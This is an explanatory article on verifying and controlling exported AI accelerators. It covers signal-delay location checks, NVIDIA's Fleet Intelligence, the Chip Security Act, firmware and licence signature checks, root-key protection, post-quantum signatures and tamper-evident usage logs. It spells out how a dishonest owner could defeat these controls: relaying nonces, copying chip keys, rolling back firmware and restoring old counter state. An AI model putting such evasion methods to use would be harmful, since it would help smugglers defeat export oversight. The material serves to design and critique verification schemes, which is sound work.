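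The landmarks wouldn't cost much compared with the chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has estimated that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ordinary cloud servers would cost less, and a demonstration with H100s used Google's as landmarks. The verifier would then have to trust Google about where those servers were, because an error in a landmark's location shifts the whole circle.

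### Copied keys and silent chips

Measuring signal delay stops the long-distance relay attacks that a nonce alone can't stop. Suppose the smuggler leaves a small computer in Kuala Lumpur to forward each nonce to the chip in Shenzhen. The detour adds about 2,500 kilometres each way, so the signed answer can't reach Singapore in less than 28 milliseconds. A relay between two buildings in the same city would still work, because it adds only a fraction of a millisecond.

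The same small computer would pass the delay check if it held a copy of the chip's private key. The check would correctly measure the distance to that computer, but the chip could be somewhere else. Delay checks are therefore only as reliable as the accelerator's protection of its key. The risk of copied keys is also what led Tee and Happel to propose fingerprints.

A chip that is switched off can't respond. New chips spend weeks in crates and warehouses, and smugglers can divert them before anyone installs them. A working chip in a Chinese data center with no connection to the landmarks can't respond either, so a regulator can't distinguish it from a spare on a shelf in Malaysia.

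How the regulator treats silent chips therefore matters. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and 2% are normally out of use, which leaves 200 silent on a typical day. If the regulator accepts this without question, the owner could sell 150 of them and say that they were awaiting repair. Inspecting ten of the silent chips at random would almost certainly expose the sale, because the chance that all ten were still there is less than one in a million. If only five were missing, the same inspection would find at least one missing chip about 23% of the time. The inspector would also have to switch on each of the ten chips and have it sign a nonce, to rule out dummies like those in the Supermicro case.

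Location is only part of compliance. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes checking where chips are from checking who has access to them and what they use them for. If a Chinese company rents GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, no chip moves, so the chips still pass every delay-based location check. BIS issued rules against such remote arrangements in November 2026.

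### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's tracking tool began as a way to monitor the health of data center GPUs. NVIDIA announced it in 2025 as an optional service that customers installed themselves, and made it generally available in 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence. A small open-source agent runs on each server and sends data to NVIDIA's cloud service. Daily or on request, the agent also collects signed evidence from the GPU and sends it to NVIDIA's remote attestation service.

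The service combines hardware-signed data with data that is only as trustworthy as the agent that reports it. According to NVIDIA, it supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but attestation works only on the last two.

| Data | Source | Can the server's owner falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration | Signed by the GPU (Blackwell and Vera Rubin only) | Not without the GPU's key |
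| Temperature, power, utilization and errors | Reported by the agent | Yes, by changing the agent or the software beneath it |
| Which servers belong to which site | Set up when servers join the service | Probably, because the owner enrols them |

The tool therefore provides no cryptographic evidence for Hopper, even though an H100 can sign attestation reports when a confidential virtual machine uses it. This gap matters for export control because vendors were openly selling H100s in a Shenzhen market, according to a report cited by Transformer. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, attributes the early focus on Blackwell to its stronger attestation features. TechRound reports that NVIDIA was considering options for the older generations.

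NVIDIA's technical introduction doesn't explain how the tool establishes location. TechRound, relaying Reuters, describes timing checks between customers' machines and NVIDIA's servers. Tom's Hardware mentions Wi-Fi positioning and IP addresses, which are weak evidence because an owner can forward traffic.

Timing would be better, but only if NVIDIA times the GPU's signed response. If it times the server and checks the GPU's signature separately, an owner could put a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer the timing checks and forward attestation requests to a GPU in China. Both checks would pass, because the signed measurements don't depend on how long they take to arrive. An auditor should ask NVIDIA whether it uses the same signed exchange to verify the GPU's identity and measure the response time, and who chooses the nonce for that exchange.

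On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in AI computing) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company described the tool as a secure way to verify the location and identity of its products, and said it already monitored more than 100,000 GPUs. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that the information is for Commerce Department audits. NVIDIA will also continue to visit customers' sites to check that the products are still there.

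The figure of 100,000 is small compared with the more than 450,000 advanced AI chips that, by one estimate, smugglers took to China in 2024 and 2025. Most, if not all, of the monitored GPUs also belonged to customers who had volunteered, which smugglers were very unlikely to do.

Requiring the tool should lead some less willing customers to adopt it. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at the server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that the company would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval to buy GPUs. This suggests that a requirement will work best on companies that hope to buy more chips. A shell company that expects to disappear after one shipment has little reason to install the agent, although NVIDIA could at least detect the omission if it knew where each chip was supposed to go.

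### The Chip Security Act and the dispute over tracking

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make chipmakers keep track of exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in late March 2026, about a week after prosecutors unsealed the Supermicro indictment. The vote was 42 to 0, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, which relays Bloomberg. That version didn't require location-tracking technology or a remote off switch, and it let companies count some existing security practices toward compliance. It also directed the Commerce Department to write rules on reporting unauthorized chip movements and changes of end user. Companies, not the government, would hold the location data and report credible signs of diversion, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill.

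Chipmakers initially objected that tracking might not work. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, joined other trade groups in asking Congress to fully review technical feasibility before passing any law. In March 2026 the association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Democratic congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course they could track the chips. They never put this in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment.

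NVIDIA's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that tracking in general is infeasible, but it doesn't settle the harder technical question of how well tracking resists a dishonest owner. The H100 demonstration showed that a chip can give timed, signed answers. It did not show that a smuggler with a laboratory couldn't extract the signing key.

Three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the available methods in 2026. One of them, Jacob Feldgoise, explained the results to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. They assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person visits and signal-delay checks met all four criteria. Inspections by mail or video, inventory software, GPS, and methods that infer location from a chip's network connections all fell short on security,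 and some had other weaknesses.

The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips the two acceptable methods would find for their cost. In every scenario, delay checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. The researchers still consider the limitations of delay checks serious, and CSET recommends adding a small number of physical inspections. That seems right, because inspectors can investigate chips that don't respond and, with suitable equipment, could find a cheap computer answering in a GPU's place. Delay checks would also find fewer chips for the same money if smugglers learned to copy keys cheaply.

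In China, the concern is that tracking could give the United States control over chips that Chinese companies have bought legally. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned NVIDIA over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator as saying that US experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in NVIDIA's products. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained kill switches or backdoors, and argued that both would be bad ideas.

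The regulator published no evidence of a shutdown mechanism. Checking a chip's location by signal delay doesn't need one, since the chip only has to sign a nonce, and the check reveals nothing to the landmark about the data the chip is processing. But the worry about tracking has some basis, because a customer who must run NVIDIA's agent sends much more than a signature to an American company, which will use the tool to support US government audits. Some buyers may therefore prefer Chinese chips, even if they accept that there is no backdoor.

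The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. By December 4, 2026, the act was close to becoming law but had not passed. According to Eastland, House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and the last senator whose approval they needed had given it on December 3. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

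The word "or" could let exporters comply with the law without getting a timed signature from a chip, if the Commerce Department accepts inventory software on its own. A smuggler who controls a server can make that software report that chips are still there months after they left, and CSET's researchers judged such software insufficiently secure.

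## Who may sign orders to a chip: firmware, licences and manufacturer keys

A regulator can use tracking to find a chip, but controlling what the chip does depends on orders such as firmware updates, operating licences and policy changes. By forging these orders, an intruder could remove an accelerator's protections, and an owner could remove a regulator's limits. The chip therefore has to check that each order comes from somebody entitled to send it.

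In these checks, the outsider signs and the chip verifies, which is the reverse of attestation. The chip needs only a public key to verify a signature, so an attacker who opens the chip finds nothing that helps to forge an order. The attacker must instead steal the signer's private key, trick the signer, replace the public key in the chip, or make the chip skip the check. The signature alone also identifies who sent the order, which a one-way SPDM handshake doesn't do.

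### How a chip checks its firmware

A firmware file usually includes the public key for checking its signature, but the chip can't simply trust that key, because an attacker would include their own. The manufacturer therefore fixes the key, or a hash of it, in the hardware. A hash takes less space. One of the public keys that Caliptra accepts is 2,592 bytes long, while the hash in its fuses is 48 bytes. According to the CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra's fixed boot code checks new firmware roughly as follows:

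1. It hashes the list of the manufacturer's approved keys in the firmware file and compares the result with the hash in the fuses.
2. It checks that the key behind the signature is on the list, and that no fuse marks it as revoked.
3. It verifies the manufacturer's signature on a short header, then the owner's signature on the same header.
4. It uses a hash in the header to check the table of contents, and the hashes in that table to check each piece of firmware.
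5. It rejects the firmware if its security version is lower than the minimum in the fuses.

Signing only the header saves time at start-up and still protects the rest. If an attacker changes one byte of the firmware, its hash no longer matches the one in the table of contents. Correcting the table changes the table's hash, which then no longer matches the one in the header, and correcting the header invalidates the signatures.

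The list can hold up to four elliptic-curve keys. If someone steals one, the manufacturer can sign with another and burn the fuse that revokes the stolen key. But this fuse has to be burned on every chip, including chips whose owners want the stolen key to keep working.

Requiring the owner's signature on updates protects a cloud company against a careless or compromised manufacturer, since a thief with only the manufacturer's key can't update the company's chips. The requirement is less useful to a regulator, because an owner can also refuse to sign an update that adds restrictions.

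The version check prevents rollback, in which an attacker installs old firmware with a known flaw. If security version 7 repairs a flaw in version 6, the manufacturer's signature on version 6 is still valid, so a signature check alone would accept it. The version check uses a counter made of fuses, which can only go up because a burned fuse cannot be restored. Once seven fuses are burned, the chip permanently rejects version 6. Caliptra has 128 fuse bits for this counter, enough for 128 increases if each one burns a single fuse.

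Rollback protection starts only when somebody raises the counter. After that, the owner can't return to an older version even if the new one is unreliable, so manufacturers may hesitate to raise the counter. Caliptra has another fuse that turns the version check off, but the boot code includes this setting in its measurements, so a verifier can refuse a chip with the check turned off.

An attacker with physical access to the chip could disturb its voltage during the check. CHIPS Alliance recommends that the chip repeat critical decisions and monitor for such disturbances, but leaves attacks that open the chip's package out of scope. An owner trying to escape a regulator's restrictions might well attempt such attacks.

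### The flaw in AMD's microcode check

An attacker can get past a signature check without stealing the key. In February 2025, Google and AMD disclosed a flaw in how AMD processors check updates to their microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. Google's advisory, reproduced in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), attributes the flaw to an insecure hash function. With a weak hash, a signature on one file can also be valid for another, as in the toy example where two different reports had the same total. Google's researchers wrote their own microcode, and AMD's processors accepted it.

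An attacker needed administrator privileges on the host, outside any virtual machine. A dishonest cloud operator has those privileges and could have used malicious microcode to break into a customer's confidential virtual machine. Google's demonstration made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. To keep the demonstration harmless, Google also marked each result as invalid, so correctly written software wouldn't use it.

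Josh Eads, Kristoffer Janke, Eduardo Vela Nava, Tavis Ormandy and Matteo Rizzo of Google found the flaw, CVE-2024-56161, and reported it on September 25, 2024. AMD gave its customers a fix in December under an embargo. In January, Ormandy wrote on a public mailing list that a computer maker seemed to have leaked the patch. The February advisory covered Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors, and AMD added Zen 5 in April 2025.

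AMD's fix is new microcode, which computer makers deliver in a BIOS update, plus new SEV firmware for some processors. A customer can check the SEV-SNP attestation report to confirm that the operator has installed the fix. On Milan processors the report is now weak evidence of this, because an operator using Shen and Qin's attack can sign a report as if the newest firmware were running.

Repairs were still incomplete more than a year after the disclosure. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that an operating system update can't fully fix the flaw, so each machine needs a BIOS update from its manufacturer. AMD also changed its signature format, and machines with an old BIOS can't verify the new one. These machines can't load microcode released after October 2025, so they also miss later security fixes.

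The flaw affected CPUs, which GPUs in confidential mode depend on. An equivalent flaw in an accelerator's boot code could be harder to repair, because the manufacturer can't change that code after production.

### Licences to operate

Some researchers propose accelerators that work at full speed only with a current licence, a signed file that the chip itself checks. O'Gara and colleagues describe a system that meters the chip's work and slows or stops the chip when its allowance runs out. A smuggled chip would lose most of its value once its last licence was used up.

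A licence for one chip might look like this:

| Field | Example | What the owner could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identifier | 5E21 | Use one licence on every chip |
| Licence number | 14 | Use the same licence again and again |
| Allowance | 500 hours of work | Run the chip indefinitely on one licence |
| Signature | Made with the licensing authority's private key | Write new licences |

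Each licence has a number so that the owner can't reuse it. Without one, the owner could load the licence, run the chip for 500 hours, and then load the same file again. The signature would still be valid and 5E21 would still be the right chip, so the chip would allow another 500 hours, and the owner could repeat this for as long as the chip lasted. With a number, the chip records that it has used licence 14 and will next accept only 15 or higher. O'Gara and colleagues write that the chip would reject any number lower than its most recent one. It also has to reject an equal number, or licence 14 would work twice.

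An expiry date would be simpler for the authority, but the chip would need a clock that the owner can't set back. O'Gara and colleagues mention a proposal to count clock cycles instead. At 1.5 billion cycles per second, 500 hours of work is 2.7 quadrillion cycles. The counter doesn't advance while the chip is off, so the owner could save the allowance for later. Owners could also attack the meter, or the mechanism that stops the chip, without forging a licence.

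*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) uses a nonce instead of a stored licence number. The chip generates the nonce, a random number, which the owner sends to the authority. The authority returns a licence that is valid only for that number. An old licence fails because its number doesn't match the chip's current one. The chip's usage allowance resets to zero at every power-on, so the owner has no stored balance to restore.

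Petrie would put thousands of these checks in each accelerator, each controlling a small but essential circuit. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits beside them. Each check needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would add 400 million, equal to 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The public key is part of the circuit, and the main design stores no secret on the chip.

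Without a secret in the chip, the scheme is open to something like a relay attack, because a random number doesn't show which chip it came from. Suppose a company is licensed to run 100 chips in Malaysia but has secretly moved 40 of them to China. It could forward the nonces from China with the rest, and the authority would see 100 ordinary requests. To detect this, the authority would need each chip to sign its nonce with a device key and answer a location check, but the system would then depend again on how well the chip protects that key.

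Licences also create a new way to stop a data center. Anyone who cuts the connection to the authority could disable the chips once their allowances run out. Petrie therefore suggests licences that last for days and backup routes such as satellite links or physically carried storage devices. If the authority permanently lost its signing keys, every chip that relied on them would stop working.

All of this is still only proposed for AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues called the research nascent in 2025, and no accelerator on sale seems to require such a licence. The closest commercial precedent they give is Intel On Demand, which sells licences that unlock certain chip functions.

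Adding licence checks to the silicon would also take years. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that changing the leading accelerator designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers had started when the paper appeared in April 2025, both stages would have finished between the end of 2028 and early 2033. A firmware-based licence could come much sooner and might work on existing accelerators, but it would be easier to defeat with a physical attack.

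### Guarding the root key

A manufacturer's root key is a far more valuable target than any chip's key. Everybody who checks an NVIDIA GPU relies on the same root certificate, so a thief with its private key could certify any number of chips that don't exist. No higher key can revoke the root, so NVIDIA would have to persuade every verifier to replace it, and then issue new certificates for genuine chips.

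Someone who stole the firmware signing key could sign malicious firmware that a whole product line would accept at start-up. But on a chip with sound attestation, the firmware's measurement wouldn't match the published reference values, so a verifier would reject it unless the thief could also sign false reference values. It is therefore safer to keep separate keys for firmware, reference values and device certificates.

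Companies usually protect a root key by using it rarely. NVIDIA's root key only has to sign the certificates for GPU models, while a key further down the chain certifies individual chips. A root key used this rarely can stay on an offline computer in a vault. The key that certifies chips has to be available whenever the factory is running, so it is easier to steal, but the company can revoke it and create another.

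Companies commonly keep such keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-responding device that signs data without releasing the private key. This makes the key hard to copy, but an intruder who controls the computer that sends requests to the HSM may still be able to get malicious firmware signed.

Several parties can reduce this risk by sharing the power to sign. In a 3-of-5 system, five parties each hold a key, and the chip accepts an order only with valid signatures from at least three of them. Suppose each key has a 1% chance per year of falling into a thief's hands, and each holder has a separate 1% chance of losing their key or refusing to sign:

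| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that the holders can't sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 3 of 5 | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 4.9% |

The 3-of-5 system does well on both risks, but these figures hold only if the failures are independent. If all five parties bought the same model of HSM, a single flaw could expose all five keys. An intruder might not even need keys if the three signers approved whatever file a shared server sent them. Each party should build the firmware from source and compare the hashes before signing.

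Petrie also recommends using different licensing keys for different batches of chips, so that a theft affects only one batch, and keeping backups in several places in case somebody destroys the originals. Each backup is another copy that could be stolen, which is a further reason to divide the authority to sign.

A public record of certificates would help expose misuse. If the manufacturer had to publish every device certificate, and verifiers rejected any that weren't in the record, a thief couldn't use a fake certificate without publishing it. Outside auditors could then repeat the factory's check of the number of certificates against the number of chips. Apple does something similar for software. According to Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, Apple publishes every production build of Private Cloud Compute in a public log, and users' devices communicate only with machines whose measurements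 match the log.

Thieves have stolen signing keys from hardware companies. In 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ took two of NVIDIA's code-signing certificates, with their private keys, and criminals used them to sign malware. The certificates had expired, but Windows would still load drivers signed with them. They were for PC software, and the theft isn't known to have exposed the keys for GPU firmware or device identities. In 2023 attackers published keys belonging to the PC maker MSI, including some used to check computers' start-up firmware. Computers with the matching public-key hash in their fuses couldn't simply switch to a new key.

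### Why rival states may not accept one company's root

Suppose China and the United States agree to limit their AI chips, and both accept NVIDIA's root certificate. The US government could secretly order NVIDIA to certify laptops as H100s. The laptops could answer Chinese inspectors in a declared data center while the real GPUs ran elsewhere. NVIDIA could also sign firmware that spied on chips in China or disabled them. Because China couldn't easily rule out either possibility, it could reject the arrangement without evidence that either had happened. The United States would have the same objection to a Chinese manufacturer's root certificate.

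*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a small security processor that sits between each accelerator and the outside world, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor's design would be fully open so that every state could check it for backdoors.

Publishing a chip's design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Baker and colleagues say that checking a scanned chip layout against its published design still needs research. Even if the security processor is open, the accelerator beside it will probably remain proprietary, and a backdoor in the accelerator might bypass the security processor. Petrie and colleagues' arrangement reduces this danger by routing all data to and from the accelerator through the security processor, but that processor would have to keep up with a very fast chip.

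**Joint inspection of samples.** Inspectors from both sides could choose finished chips at random, take them apart and image the circuits. This works best against large-scale cheating. If a factory altered 10,000 chips out of 100,000, a sample of 30 would include at least one altered chip about 96% of the time. If it altered only 10, a sample of 300 would include none of them about 97% of the time. Destroying 300 chips at $30,000 each would cost $9 million.

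Even if the sample includes an altered chip, inspectors might not spot the alteration among billions of transistors. Images also could not show whether the factory had kept copies of the chips' secret keys. Generating the keys after delivery, with random data from both sides, would protect better against that.

Each chip could have two identity keys, one certified under each side's own root, and a verifier could require responses signed with both. A state that secretly certified a laptop's key as a chip's would then still need a second key certified by the other side. Caliptra enforces a similar rule for firmware, which must be signed by both the manufacturer and the owner. A state could also make its own root-of-trust chip, since Google says that anyone may manufacture OpenTitan.

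The two roots wouldn't be very independent if one factory made the silicon for both, because it might copy both keys. Separate chips from separate factories would avoid this, but each side would then worry about what the other's chip could do inside its servers. Either side could also block every update by refusing to sign.

A larger group of signers has similar problems. Suppose the United States and an ally hold two of five keys, China and an ally hold two, and a neutral state holds the fifth. Under a 3-of-5 rule, either side could impose new restrictions on the other by winning over the neutral state. A 4-of-5 rule would require at least one signature from each side, but it would also let either side block any change, including an urgent security fix.

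Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring chips to install an update regularly, for example every three months, or stop working. A dispute between the signers could then stop every chip covered by the agreement. To prevent this, and to protect owners from ever-stricter rules, the chips could always return to a permanently approved version of the firmware that sets a few basic limits, such as a maximum number of connected chips.

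This fallback conflicts with rollback protection. If researchers later found a flaw in the permanently approved version, the chips would have to keep accepting that version, and an owner could install it to exploit the flaw. The fallback version would therefore have to be very small and very well tested. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies for verifying an AI agreement don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to break them.

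### Quantum computers and long-lived chips

Anyone with a large enough quantum computer could work out private keys from RSA and elliptic-curve public keys, then forge firmware signatures for any chip that relied on those methods alone. Nobody has built one that large, but a chip sold in 2026 may still be in use when somebody does, and its manufacturer can't change the signature check in its boot code.

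Post-quantum signatures are designed to resist quantum computers. An IETF draft for small security devices covers four standard families. ML-DSA relies on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA, LMS and XMSS rely only on hash functions. Several roots of trust already support some of these:

| Root of trust | Post-quantum signatures in 2026 | Use |
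|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan, first production chip | SLH-DSA | Checking firmware at start-up |
| Caliptra 2.1 | ML-DSA or LMS for firmware; ML-DSA for certificates | Checking firmware and signing device certificates, in both cases alongside elliptic curves |
| Microchip TS1800, a separate controller | ML-DSA and LMS | Secure start-up, firmware updates and attestation |

Microchip describes the TS1800's functions in a product announcement. lowRISC says the second generation of OpenTitan will add lattice-based signatures. The CHIPS Alliance released the Caliptra 2.1 design in October 2025, according to ABI Research. Companies need time to put a new design into products, so accelerators sold in 2026 may not contain it.

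The new signatures take more space. In Caliptra's firmware file, an elliptic-curve signature occupies 96 bytes, an LMS signature 1,620 and an ML-DSA signature 4,627. The extra size hardly matters for a firmware file, but small chips may have trouble with longer certificates and attestation reports.

A manufacturer that signs with LMS must also avoid reusing one-time keys. Each LMS key contains a fixed number of them, and an attacker who sees two different messages signed with the same one may be able to forge a third. Caliptra's version allows 32,768 signatures per key, which is plenty for firmware releases, but a busy accelerator could use them up signing attestation reports. Restoring a key from backup is also dangerous, because the copy may not record which one-time keys the original used. SLH-DSA doesn't require the signer to track used keys, but its signatures are larger.

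New signature schemes can have undiscovered weaknesses. In July 2026, a weakness came to light in HAWK, one of nine signature schemes in the third round of a selection process run by NIST, the US standards agency. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with a researcher who was not a specialist in the field, found a much faster attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

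The attack exploits a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) proves that an attacker can find a private key by solving a series of shortest-vector problems, each of which involves finding the shortest step between points of a lattice. For HAWK-512, the smaller of the two sizes proposed for real use, these lattices have 257 dimensions, about half as many as before.

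For HAWK-256, a reduced version meant as a challenge for researchers, the attack cut the work of recovering a key from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Anthropic's program does this in under four hours on one 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026). For HAWK-512, the estimate fell from 2¹⁵⁰ steps to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still far more than any computer can perform. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on July 29, the day after Anthropic published it. Doubling the parameters would have restored the lost strength but made HAWK uncompetitive.

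The withdrawal did little harm because nobody had deployed HAWK. If a manufacturer had made it the only signature check in a chip's boot code, those chips would have kept the weakened method for life. ML-DSA also uses lattices, but Anthropic says the attack doesn't apply to it. Still, a method that looks sound today may weaken within a chip's lifetime, especially now that AI can do such research quickly and cheaply.

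A manufacturer can easily replace an algorithm in updatable firmware, but the fixed boot code needs at least one algorithm that will stay secure. A hash-based signature looks like the safest choice there, because the boot code already depends on a hash function to check firmware. That hash function must also be sound, as AMD's microcode flaw showed.

Caliptra requires an elliptic-curve signature and a post-quantum one on the same firmware, so an attacker has to forge both. If the chip accepted either, an attacker would need to forge only the weaker one. But the manufacturer has to choose the post-quantum scheme, LMS or ML-DSA, when it sets the fuses. If somebody broke ML-DSA ten years later, a chip set to use it couldn't switch to LMS and would have only its elliptic-curve check left.

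Even a replaceable signature algorithm has to be replaced before attackers can forge its signatures. The update that installs the new algorithm is signed with the old one, so a chip that receives it too late can't distinguish the manufacturer's update from an attacker's.

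## Logs and usage records that resist forgery

A licence can limit how many hours a chip works, but a regulator needs a log to know what the chip did in those hours. The chip's owner usually keeps that log. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) describes ordinary server logs as self-certifying, because the organization that produces them also controls the system that could change them.

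If the chip signs each entry, the owner can't alter an entry or invent one without the chip's key. But the owner can still delete entries, reorder them, cut off the latest ones, or show different versions to different readers, and the remaining signatures will all be valid. Numbering the entries exposes gaps and reordering, but not the removal of the last ten entries, because a log cut off at entry 90 looks the same as one that has only reached entry 90.

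### Chaining the entries together

A hash chain also exposes deletions and reordering, and it reduces the whole history to one short value that an outsider can store. For each new entry, the chip hashes the entry together with the previous value:

Vₙ = H(Vₙ₋₁, entry n)

Suppose a chip logs four jobs of 12, 30, 45 and 8 hours, and its owner wants to hide the 45-hour job. A toy hash chain starts from 0. For each new entry, it multiplies the previous value by 7, adds the entry and keeps the remainder after division by 101.

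| Log | Entries | Chain values |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 12, 30, 45, 8 | 12, 13, 35, **51** |
| 45-hour job removed | 12, 30, 8 | 12, 13, **99** |
| Middle jobs swapped | 12, 45, 30, 8 | 12, 28, 24, **75** |

The chip has signed 51 as its latest value. An auditor who recomputes the chain from the shortened log gets 99 and knows that something is wrong. With this toy hash, the owner could replace the last two jobs with a single 61-hour job and still end at 51. A good hash function makes it infeasible to find such a replacement.

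The owner can still drop jobs from the end of the log. After the third job, the chip's latest value was 35, so the owner could omit the fourth job and present 35 with its old, genuine signature. To prevent this, the auditor sends a nonce, and the chip signs it together with its latest value. An uncompromised chip will sign 51, the value after the fourth job.

This works only if the owner can't return the chip to its state before the fourth job. If the chip keeps its latest chain value in ordinary flash memory on the board, the owner can copy the memory after job 3 and restore the copy after job 4. The chip would then sign the auditor's fresh nonce together with the old value, 35. A hardware counter that goes up by one with each entry and never goes down prevents this. The chip stores the count with the chain value and protects both with a MAC. After the owner restores the old copy, the stored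 count is 3 but the counter reads 4, so the chip does not sign.

A log counter needs rewritable memory that only the root of trust can change. Fuses like those that block firmware rollback would soon run out, since one entry a minute means more than half a million a year. The chip also has to handle a power cut after it raises the counter but before it stores the new value. Otherwise, an honest owner could end up with a chip that won't sign.

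The closest measured prototype controls jobs instead of logging them. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a hardware gate that accepts a job only if its sequence number is higher than the last accepted job's. In tests on a small programmable chip running a language model, the gate accepted all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 jobs that the tester had changed or sent twice. It added about ten microseconds to the start of each job. But a reset clears the gate's memory of past jobs, and El-Hadedy assumes that untrusted software can't trigger one. An accelerator's owner can always switch off the power, so a log counter has to keep its value when the power is off.

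### Witnesses outside the building

A thief with the chip's signing key can sign a false history with any count. Copies of earlier values, held by people the thief doesn't control, limit the damage. Suppose a witness recorded the count 3 and the value 35. When the owner reports a fourth job of 8 hours and a new value of 51, the witness computes 7 × 35 + 8, gets a remainder of 51, and countersigns. A thief who rewrote the second job would need a fourth entry that led from 35 to the false chain's latest value, which a real hash makes infeasible to find. The thief can still rewrite any entries added since the witness last signed, so frequent countersigning is safer.

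The witness doesn't have to read the earlier entries, but it may be able to work them out from a hash by hashing every plausible number of hours until one matches. The chip can prevent this by adding a random number to each entry before hashing it.

A data center would probably merge the logs of thousands of chips, and whoever runs the merged log could show different versions to different readers. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces this problem to Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, whose designers wanted readers to compare the versions they had seen but didn't specify how. *NovaFabric* instead describes a system for recording the work of AI agents in which several independent witnesses countersign each version of the log before a reader accepts it.

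Suppose readers require signatures from three of five witnesses. Any two groups of three share at least one member, so nobody can get two conflicting versions of the log accepted unless some witness signs both. But one corrupt witness might be enough. If readers require four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to sign both versions, but two absent witnesses could then delay new versions of the log.

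### Finding one entry among a million

To check one early entry in a hash chain, an auditor has to recompute the chain from that entry to the end. In a log with a million entries, this could take a million hashes and reveal a lot about other jobs. A Merkle tree avoids both problems by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until only one value, the root, is left.

With the same toy hash, the pair 12 and 30 gives 7 × 12 + 30 = 114, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 101, and the pair 45 and 8 gives 20. Combining 13 and 20 gives a root of 10. To prove that the 45-hour job is in the log, the owner supplies only 8 and 13. The auditor combines 45 with 8 to get 20, combines 13 with 20 to get 10, and compares the result with the signed root.

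Proving that an entry belongs to a log of four entries takes two supporting hashes. *Certificate Transparency with Enhancements and Short Proofs* (2017) gives an example with eight entries, which takes three. Each doubling of the log adds one more, so 20 hashes are enough for a log of a million entries, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, they total 640 bytes.

The auditor also needs to know that today's log contains everything in last month's. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) describes Crosby and Wallach's history tree, a Merkle tree that only grows at the end. The tree gives similarly short proofs that one version extends another, so a witness can countersign a new root without receiving every new entry.

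Proving that an entry is absent takes a different kind of tree. *F-PKI* (2021) describes a sparse Merkle tree, which has a fixed place for every possible entry, so an empty place proves absence. A regulator could use one to show that a seized chip was never in the register. But *SoK* (2023), a survey of such logs, reports that trees designed for look-ups need much longer proofs to show that nobody has removed an entry, so some systems combine both kinds of tree.

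### Recording what a chip trained

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) contains the best-known proposal for applying such logs to AI training. At random moments, a chip's firmware would briefly pause the chip, copy the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory to the owner's storage, and log a hash of the copy. The timing has to be random because the owner could otherwise swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot.

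The chip could keep the hashes in memory that only its firmware can write to. Alternatively, it could sign each hash, send it to a server the inspector trusts, and wait for an acknowledgement before resuming work. The server would provide independent evidence of the hashes, and the chip would stop working if its owner cut the connection.

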